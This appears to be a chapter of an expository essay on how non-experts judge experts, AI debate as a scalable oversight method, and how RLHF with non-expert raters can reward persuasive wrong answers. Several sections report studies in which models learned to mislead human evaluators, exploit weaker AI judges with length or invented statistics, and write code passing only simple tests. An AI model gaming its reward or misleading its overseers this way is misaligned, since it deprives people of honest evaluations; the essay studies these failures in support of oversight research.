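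To use this method, a novice has to recognize when an expert has answered an objection. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives an example in which this is easy. A man who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils of transitional species. When a paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the man repeats that there are none, and anyone can see that he hasn't replied. But if he had said that two of the animals in the series can't be ancestors of whales because they were reptiles, Anderson observes, his answer would have had the form of a rational response, although its content is wrong. A listener who didn't know that these animals were mammals would think the paleontologist still had something to answer. The method therefore works much less well when people invent replies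 than when they ignore objections.

Goldman also lists four kinds of evidence that don't come from the arguments. A novice can ask how many other experts agree with each side. He can look at how people qualified to assess experts have rated the two, including by granting them degrees and licenses. He can look for interests that might bias them. Goldman cites a review of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Finally, the novice can check how often each expert has been right before, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence.

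Counting experts is less informative than it seems. Suppose that two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

P(X believes it | true) / P(X believes it | false) × P(Y believes it | X does, true) / P(Y believes it | X does, false)

If each expert is four times as likely to believe the claim when it is true, and they reach their views independently, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. A novice who started at 50% should then be about 94% confident. But if Y believes whatever X believes, the second fraction is 1, and the novice should be only 80% confident, the same as if he had heard from X alone. Goldman shows that even if Y doesn't always follow X, his agreement adds nothing as long as he is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. A third doctor who just accepts what the first one wrote in the patient's notes therefore gives the patient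 no further reason to go home.

### Fields that outsiders can test

A novice can use an expert's track record only if he can judge the outcomes himself. Goldman points out that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Few people can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to tell.

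Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* applies this idea to whole fields. Drivers can tell whether a mechanic has fixed their car. Few passengers could assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust the profession and the licenses it grants. Outsiders can't test particle physics directly in this way, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and outsiders can see that reactors work.

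Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has neither a test outsiders can use nor a link to a field that has one, so that only experts can recognize other experts. His likeliest examples are morality and the appreciation of art, and he suspects there may be many more. A person with bad moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share his faults, and they will make his judgment worse. This can happen even if he is conscientious and nobody is trying to deceive him. Nguyen allows that there may be no perfect islands, but he thinks some fields are more isolated than others.

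Patients can see that many medical treatments work, which gives the patient with chest pain a reason to prefer either doctor to a faith healer. But it doesn't help him choose between the two doctors, because both have the license and training that medicine's success gives him reason to trust.

Anderson is more optimistic about laypeople. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge scientists by their expertise, their honesty and whether they respond to criticism from their peers. Her warning signs include conflicts of interest, quotations taken out of context and a habit of going to the press before publishing in journals. The layperson can then find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson tried this with global warming, using only the first results of a simple search and the pages they linked to. These led her to a survey of scientific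 papers in which 75% endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

She also acknowledges that many Americans did not accept the consensus, although they could have found it just as easily. She puts this down partly to irresponsible media and partly to people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values. Her argument convincingly shows that laypeople can identify a consensus on questions that thousands of scientists have studied. Before there is a consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment. Nobody has surveyed the experts about the patient, and he can't suspend judgment because he has to either stay or go home.

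### Making AI systems argue

A novice also has no consensus to consult about a new answer from an AI system. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge who knows less than they do. Developers would train the systems to win, which would give each a reason to point out the other's mistakes and avoid claims that its opponent could refute. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

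A debate can also make a long argument short enough to judge. Suppose two systems get different results from a calculation of 1,024 steps, and the judge can check one step but not all of them. The systems compare their values after step 512. If the values match, the calculations diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. The systems then split that half and repeat the comparison. After ten rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

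Irving and colleagues made this idea precise by comparing debate with results in complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarizes their result as showing that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a limited amount of computation can correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE. This class includes problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but that may take an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues wrote that finding out whether debate works with human judges would take significant research.

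In Goldman's terms, the judge of the calculation follows the argument directly only at the last step, which he has to be able to check himself. For everything else, he relies on a capable opponent not having objected, so the opponent has to be able to find any mistake.

### Judges who have not read the story

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images. The debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify the images more accurately. Later researchers tested debate on reading comprehension. The debaters had read a story and argued about a question on it to a judge who had read little or none of it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried this with people as debaters and judges. Debates of one or two rounds did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

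Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges could not see the science fiction stories, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop. In each turn, a debater could reveal up to 250 characters of the story, which the software marked as genuine quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the right answer half of the time and a wrong one the other half.

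Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a consultant, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistakes with consultants, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect debate to work better with more skillful debaters and consultancy to work worse with more skillful consultants. When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, however, they found no difference between the two methods.

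In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a story that the judges couldn't see. Debate helped both human and AI judges, and it helped them more when the debaters were more persuasive.

The judges in these studies lacked information, but they had all the training they needed, because anyone who can read a story can understand a sentence from it. If one debater says that the captain never left the ship, and the other quotes a line in which he walks across the planet, the judge can see who is right. A quotation from a laboratory report would help the patient with chest pain much less. He could confirm that his troponin was 40 without knowing what that meant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that researchers have also found a smaller advantage for debate when judges can read the whole story. They take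 this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

### AI judges who can see the whole problem

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, with AI judges weaker than the debaters. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. It did better than consultancy, but the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. As Elasky and colleagues argue, this can make consultancy look worse than it would if the consultant gave the answer it believed.

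Forcing a model to take a side can affect the debate too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. This tendency favors the truth only on questions where the models are usually right.

Elasky and colleagues let the models choose what to argue. One model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. A second, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, and how much the judge improved when it heard the critic as well as the proposer. The last column is in points on a measure of how well the judge recognized both right and wrong solutions.

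| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five judges. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before, so their truth advantage grew. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

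A large gap in ability between debater and judge did not guarantee a benefit, as the second row shows. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. The two judges that gained nothing mostly relied on the critic's word, and they checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

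A critic can help a great deal when the judge has the necessary knowledge but hasn't used it. For example, a critic might say that a program fails when the input is zero. The judge can then work through what the program does with zero, even if it would not have thought to try that input. A critic could also have helped the Loughborough students by telling them to test the claim about remainders on 9.

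In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding whether each answer was correct. When the judge saw only the solution, the model gradually learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic could attack the solution before the judge decided, the judge kept roughly its initial accuracy for much longer. With a critic, the model's best score on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

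In early attempts, though, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. A debater trained to win helps the judge only as long as being right is the easiest way to win. Kenton and colleagues solved the length problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, but this sometimes stopped the critic from explaining a point fully. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

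### People who do not know the subject

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people and chose ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). About half started with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group questioned a single AI consultant, which argued for the right statement in some sessions and the wrong one in others.

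| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52% | 63% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50% | 54% |
| Questioned one consultant | 51% | 49% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. That gain also looks larger than it is, because these people began below 50% and a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by about 9 of the 16 points. The second group's gain is more reassuring because its members started near 50%. Together, the three groups that read debates went from roughly 48% to 59%. This benefit is real but small, and 59% is far below the 84% that Michael's judges reached with quotations from the story.

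The participants mostly lacked facts, although Carro and colleagues describe the topics as requiring expertise. Anyone can understand that supersonic airliners once carried passengers, and could confirm it with a quick search. But the participants had only the debaters' word for it and, unlike Michael's judges, saw no quotations that they knew to be genuine. The experiment shows how well people can choose between two plausible accounts when they can't check either. It is weaker evidence about people who have all the facts but don't know how to weigh them.

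Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which went from 63% to 62%. Nobody with the right answer could show the others why it was right, as someone can with the bat-and-ball puzzle. Combining people's votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

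Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. These models could often answer correctly without the debate, so hearing it could lead them to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

### When nobody can find the flaw

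The debate about the calculation works because the honest system has done every step and can identify where its values differ from its opponent's. But in many arguments, an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

Suppose the dishonest debater says that an enormous number is prime. He divides the possible factors into a million ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor of the number. In fact, the number is the product of two large primes, and the smaller one lies in one of the ranges, so one of his statements is false and the other 999,999 are true. The honest debater can quickly find out that the number isn't prime, using a standard test that doesn't reveal the factors. But when the judge asks her which statement is false, she doesn't know, and neither does her opponent. If she guesses, she will almost certainly pick a range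 he is right about.

In this case, she could show the judge the test instead. Most subjects have no such shortcut, so she could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Ruling against her for that would reward a false argument, but a judge who accepted her objection would also have to reject sound arguments whenever an opponent raised it. Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

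In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate to deal with it. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other states how probable each one is, so she never has to name the false one. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest one needs, provided that certain "stability" assumptions hold. Roughly, small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. The argument about ranges seems to violate this, because an error of one in a million in each probability could change the conclusion about whether the number is prime. The result also concerns what ideal debaters could do, and it doesn't show that people could judge such debates well.

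### Small questions that are still hard

Even if debaters can narrow a dispute to one small question, the judge may not be able to answer it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in AI safety research. Irving, who proposed debate, co-wrote it. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to use.

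Debate might break that decision into parts. One part could be how much we can learn about the new system from an experiment on a model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts might disagree even on this narrow question, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate and similar methods assume a person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. They think dividing up a problem is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but that nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

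The judge also has to combine the parts of the argument. If every step of a deductive argument holds, so does the conclusion. But a safety assessment may rest on ten papers that each make it somewhat more likely that the system is safe. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they provide much less support than they seem to. Goldman found the same problem in counting experts, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method deals with it satisfactorily. Debaters that are copies of one model may also share a mistaken belief, and neither will then challenge the other about it.

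### What an opponent can supply

The two doctors show how much an opponent can add. The first doctor says that kidney disease often raises troponin. This is true, but the patient can't tell that anything is missing. The second doctor replies that troponin in people with kidney disease is usually high but steady, while this patient's rose between the first test and the second. He would never have thought to ask about that. If the first doctor agrees that kidney patients' troponin is usually steady, and had simply overlooked the second result, the patient can compare the two numbers himself and see that she has a point. He still knows very little medicine, but he has good reason to believe the one rule he needed, because the doctor it counts against accepts it too.

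Suppose the first doctor replies instead that the rise is too small to matter, because the test itself varies by about that much. The second doctor disagrees. The patient now has all the facts either doctor is relying on, and he understands what they disagree about. He still can't say who is right, because that depends on how large a change doctors usually see in patients like him who are not having a heart attack. He could go by which doctor seems more impressive, but Goldman warns that he may only be picking the better speaker.

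He would do better to ask both doctors what result from another blood test in a few hours would change their minds. If they name the same figure, he can tell for himself from the result which of them is right.

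## What happens when AI is trained on the approval of people who do not know the subject?

A patient who picks the wrong doctor bears most of the harm himself. But developers train AI systems on raters' choices between answers, so when a rater picks the worse of two answers about chest pain, the mistake can affect everyone who later asks the system about it.

### How approval becomes a training signal

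The standard method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The system writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the developer adjusts it until the scores match the raters' choices as well as possible under a formula like this:

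P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

For example, if answer A scores two points more than answer B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the AI system to write answers that score highly. Training needs far more scores than people could provide, so the reward model provides them instead.

Nothing in the formula refers to the truth, so true answers get higher scores only if raters tend to prefer them or like some other feature they have. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three things: what the developer wants, such as correct answers; what raters approve of; and what the reward model scores highly. When raters get questions outside the subjects they know, a problem called expertise mismatch, their approval differs more from what the developer wants,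 and the reward model learns their mistakes.

### The favorite of 16 answers

During training, an AI system produces a great many answers, and the kinds that people approve of become more common. A weakness in those people's judgment can therefore matter a great deal, even if it would rarely matter in conversation, where they hear whatever the speaker happens to say.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the answers a system writes to a medical question are correct. The other 5% are wrong, but they sound so good that a rater who doesn't know medicine prefers them to every correct answer. If he sees a single answer, it will be wrong 5% of the time. If he picks his favorite of 16, it will be wrong whenever at least one of the 16 is wrong, and the probability of that is

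1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 0.56

The table shows how often the rater's favorite is wrong for different numbers of candidates. The lower rows are for raters who know more and so have fewer wrong answers that appeal to them. (All other answers are correct.)

| Share of answers that are wrong but appealing | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 56% | 96% |
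| 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 8% | 27% |

A developer who checked the first rater's choices on random pairs of answers might not be alarmed, because the rater would prefer a wrong answer to a right one in only 9.5% of pairs. Most pairs contain two correct answers. A rater who chose at random would do much less harm, since he would pick a wrong answer 5% of the time however many candidates he saw. The first rater does more harm because he consistently prefers the same kind of wrong answer. Adding raters who share that preference doesn't help unless enough others know the subject to outvote them.

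Better raters help, but choosing from more candidates can cancel the gain. A rater who is fooled by only a tenth as many wrong answers still picks a wrong answer 27% of the time when choosing from 64 candidates.

The example exaggerates in some ways. No real rater is so consistent, and developers usually limit how far training can move a system from where it began. RLHF also usually makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, rather than picking one answer from a fixed batch. Because the reward model also scores answers to questions that no rater has seen, a mistaken preference can spread to those questions.

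### An experiment on misled evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models to win approval on two tasks and compared how often people accepted the models' wrong answers before and after training.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

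Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. The table shows false acceptances only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
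| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators worked as hard after training as before, but the answers they were judging had changed. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running a few tests of their own. One faulty program passed every test the evaluator wrote, but only 27% of the full set.

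These evaluators mainly lacked time. They had the whole passage or could run the program, and they knew how to read and code. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when evaluators lack expertise, but someone who can't understand a medical argument is presumably at least as easy to mislead as someone who has no time to check it.

### What the reward model had not read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have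 recognized it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The researchers then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training now raised the newer model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. Without the full passages, its accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounted for most of the improvement.

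Wen's group replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because people who supervise AI often can't check everything either. The original paper, however, doesn't mention this limit and presents the setup as ordinary practice. Chandna and colleagues seem right that the results are a poor guide to how much normal training misleads people, but they re-ran only one of the three setups, once, and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming task had milder faults of the same kind, such as about a third of the problem descriptions being cut off.

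The corrected experiment may be more relevant to expertise mismatch than the original. A reward model without the passage is much like a rater who has never studied medicine, because both can judge only how convincing an argument sounds. When the reward model had the passage, training on its scores produced more correct answers. We can't tell how much of this improvement came from better judging, because the model being trained also had the passage.

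Chandna and colleagues accept that the general danger is clear in theory and has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also saw it when they trained a model to please a weaker AI judge of mathematics.

### Finding raters who know the subject

The obvious remedy is to give each question to someone who knows the subject, but developers haven't always done this. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024 that recruiters for Google's rating work were contacting people who mentioned writing, editing or a humanities PhD in their online profiles.

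In December of that year, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* described a change in the instructions for contractors who rated Google's Gemini models. The contractors could previously skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they reportedly had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work.

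A rater who knows no medicine can judge whether an answer about chest pain is clear. A developer can reasonably ask such a rater only about clarity if it keeps those ratings separate from ratings of accuracy. If it combines the two into one score, a clear but wrong answer gets credit for being right.

Developers seem to have since turned to specialists, though they publish little about who rates their answers. OpenAI had 262 physicians write the scoring criteria for HealthBench, a test of medical answers it released in 2025. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to help train AI, owes much of its growth to the largest AI companies, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Neither fact shows what share of ratings now comes from people who know the subject.

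Developers also have to check whether their specialists know the subject. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, one particular person, or nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt". Among workers from an online platform, those who had declared expertise in English language were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who hadn't.

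Seven linguistics students whom Hartmann recruited locally scored 80.8%, even though English was not their first language. With so few students, their lead over the online workers could be due to chance. Hartmann thinks the label was the problem, because "English language" on the platform's form didn't clearly mean linguistics. People could also attempt the task after reading a 250-word explanation. A false claim to be a cardiologist would probably be easier to detect from a person's answers about hearts, but only if someone who knew the right answers checked them.

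Developers can test raters on questions with known answers and keep the best. Hartmann did something similar, dropping people who did badly on a few special items and keeping the more accurate half of the rest, who averaged 78.5%. But this figure overstates their accuracy, because it includes the answers Hartmann used to choose them, and some had probably just been lucky. A fair test would score the chosen raters on new questions.

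### What experts overlook

Experts can also miss errors in their own field, as the earlier experiments on unused knowledge showed. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists and engineers recruited at NASA to each write 12 questions about three of their own papers. A small, older AI model answered the questions, and the experts checked its answers.

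The experts first commented freely on the answers. All ten found mistakes about what their papers meant, including some that almost anyone else would have missed. The model wrote that a diffractive optic changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. An expert objected that the list left out diffraction, which is how the device works, as its name suggests. Earlier in the research, another expert noticed that an answer about testing a set of microphones had left out the main test. A software developer who read the same answer noticed only that it lacked detail.

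However, only one of the ten experts noticed that the model had invented citation details, such as authors, dates and page numbers, and only because the model had gotten that expert's own name wrong. The experts then rechecked the answers using a checklist of common errors. This time, eight found invented citation details according to the paper's table, though its text names only five.

There was no comparison group, so some might have found these errors on a second reading without the checklist. But they could easily have checked the citations to their own papers from the start, and apparently didn't think to. A developer who hires specialists should also tell them what to look for, or the system may learn to make up whatever they don't check.

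### Putting the knowledge in a scoring guide

Experts are expensive, and they can't read every answer a system produces in training. But they can write down what a good answer must contain, and other people or AI systems can check for it. A guide for the question about normal first recordings might require an answer to say that a normal recording doesn't rule out a heart attack and that doctors repeat the troponin test. A rater who has never heard of troponin can still check whether an answer mentions the test.

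There is some evidence that people can grade answers without specialized training when they have official answers to compare them with. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded an AI model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant laws, a task they judged not to require specialized legal training. Their grades agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people can agree and both be wrong, but that is less likely when they are comparing answers with an official one.

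*Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a researcher's web page, recommends dividing the work in a similar way. Experts should decide which points are essential, because AI models make poor suggestions, and AI should do the matching, which people find tedious. The page warns that experts may approve someone else's draft list without reading it critically.

The guide can contain mistakes too. Hartmann's instructions said that "they" is plural when it refers to "everyone" or "no one", but many participants ignored this and chose the category for a "they" that refers to nobody in particular. Hartmann revised the categories because of their choices. The AI models mostly followed the instructions. In training, a system rewarded according to a mistaken guide would learn the mistake, and an AI judge that followed the guide would not reveal it.

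A scoring guide also covers only what its writers thought of. An answer could make both points about recordings and troponin, then advise the patient to wait until morning before calling anyone. It would get full marks unless the guide also mentioned delay. Few answers might have an unlisted fault like this at first, but if those that do score even slightly better, training will make them more common. Experts would have to keep reading new answers and adding to the guide.

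### Grading questions one cannot answer

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because the models are fast and cheap. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can grade answers to questions it can't answer itself. The researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. People with degrees in financial subjects marked each answer right or wrong, using a correct answer written by a person.

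An AI judge then had to choose the better answer from pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The table shows how closely OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Answer key given to the judge | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions GPT-4o could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.86 | 0.80 |

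Without an answer key, GPT-4o was a much worse judge of responses to questions it couldn't answer than to those it could. Using its own answer as the key helped when that answer was right. When its answer was wrong, agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14, though there were so few of these questions that the drop could be due to chance. With a correct key, it graded responses to the questions it couldn't answer almost as well as the others.

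The answer key that a judge relies on has to be right. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for a widely used set of test questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3. When the researchers deliberately gave judges wrong keys, the judges rejected many correct answers.

Newer models can answer far more questions than GPT-4o, so they should also be able to grade more. But developers want to train their best systems on questions those systems still get wrong, and a judge of similar ability will often get the same questions wrong. The answer key has to come from a person or a better system that already knows the answer.

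AI judges have other weaknesses that resemble a novice's. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists studies in which AI judges favored answers that were long or neatly formatted, expressed no doubt, or came from their own family of models. Developers sometimes train judges on human ratings, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that such judges inherit the raters' biases. If those raters didn't know the subject, replacing them with a judge trained on their ratings doesn't fix the mismatch.

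AI judges don't always grade legal exams as experts do. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that when AI models took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal board, an AI judge's grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The examiners said the models' work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". *GreekBarBench* (2025) gave an AI judge a guide to each question on a Greek bar exam, with marked passages showing what to look for, but cautioned that even this couldn't guarantee grades like an expert's.

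### An AI judge built from expert interviews

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a more thorough way to pass expert knowledge to an AI judge. They interview senior experts about why they judged specific AI answers as they did. They use the interviews to write standards, which other experts apply to label more answers. They then adjust an AI judge until its labels match the experts'.

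They tried this on AI answers about the news. Two experts independently sorted the sources cited in the answers into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and agreed well (0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa). The AI judge had an F1 score of 0.81 against the experts' final labels, where F1 is a measure of accuracy and 1 is perfect. The experts agreed less on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72), but the judge's F1 was higher (0.86).

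Goldfarb and colleagues also had two AI agents devise their own standards from a short description of the task. In identifying bad sources, the judge built with experts reached an agreement (kappa) of 0.79 with the expert labels, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. They conclude that a capable model can't make up for missing expert guidance.

That conclusion is too strong. The researchers had tuned their judge to reproduce the experts' categories, while the agents had never seen an expert's label and had to guess what the panel would count as a bad source. Their low scores show that they guessed badly, but not that they judged sources badly. Even the tuned judge agreed only modestly with the experts about the overall quality of the sources in each answer (a correlation of 0.37).

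All five authors work for Forum AI, which stands to gain if developers decide they need this kind of evaluation. The paper lists tasks designed for particular customers and argues at length for independent evaluators. It says that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework", but the same objection applies to a company testing its own method. The paper does report some unflattering results. For example, its experts' agreement on the direction of political bias fell just short of the standard it had set.

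The researchers have not finished testing their judge of factual accuracy, where missing knowledge matters most. They also measured agreement on answers from models that had not been trained to please the judge. They keep their test questions secret because AI companies might otherwise train their systems to do well on them. If a developer used the judge itself as a reward, its mistakes would matter much as the rater's did in the example with 16 candidates. With an F1 of 0.81, the judge makes many mistakes that a model could learn to exploit.

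### Replacing the rater with a test

For some tasks, developers don't need anyone's approval. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. However persuasively it was written, the faulty proof about primes that many of the Loughborough students accepted would have been rejected, because it relied on a false claim, which nobody can prove.

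People still have to translate the original question into the checker's language. If they translate it wrongly, the system may get full marks for proving something else, so someone who knows the mathematics needs to read the translated question. But the translated question is usually much shorter than the proof.

Programs can be checked by running them on test cases, but the value of the check depends heavily on the quality of the tests. In Wen's programming task, a program automatically earned the reward if it passed the two simplest test cases for its problem. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests for a problem (about 34 on average), the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

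Such a test is harder to find for medical advice. A developer could use old records of patients with chest pain and reward a system for predicting which of them had had a heart attack. This would take approval out of the training, but it would reward the conclusion and ignore the argument. A system that always said "it's not your heart" would be right about most patients, whatever reasons it gave. The developer could penalize missed heart attacks more heavily, but deciding how many unnecessary hospital stays to accept to avoid one missed heart attack takes medical knowledge, and people may reasonably disagree.

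### Questions on which experts disagree

Even with correct answers to compare against, Krumdick's three graders were unanimous on only 54% of the items. The researchers dropped 13% of the items because the graders reached no clear verdict, so their results leave out the cases hardest for people to judge. Goldfarb and colleagues refer such cases to a larger group of experts and take a majority vote if that group can't agree either.

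A majority vote gives the developer a single label to train on, but the label doesn't record how close the vote was. The Loughborough mathematicians split 7 to 5 in favor of one proof and unanimously rejected another. Majority labels would mark the first as right and the second as wrong, and a system trained on them might express equal confidence in both verdicts.

Developers could keep the experts' individual verdicts and train the reward model to predict how those verdicts split. They could also reward answers that explain the disagreement. If cardiologists differ about whether a small rise in troponin matters in a patient with kidney disease, the best answer would describe the disagreement and explain what the decision depends on. A rater who doesn't know the subject may well prefer an answer that expresses no doubt, and so may an AI judge. Developers need experts to confirm that the disagreement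 is real, because a system could also learn to win approval by calling settled questions controversial.
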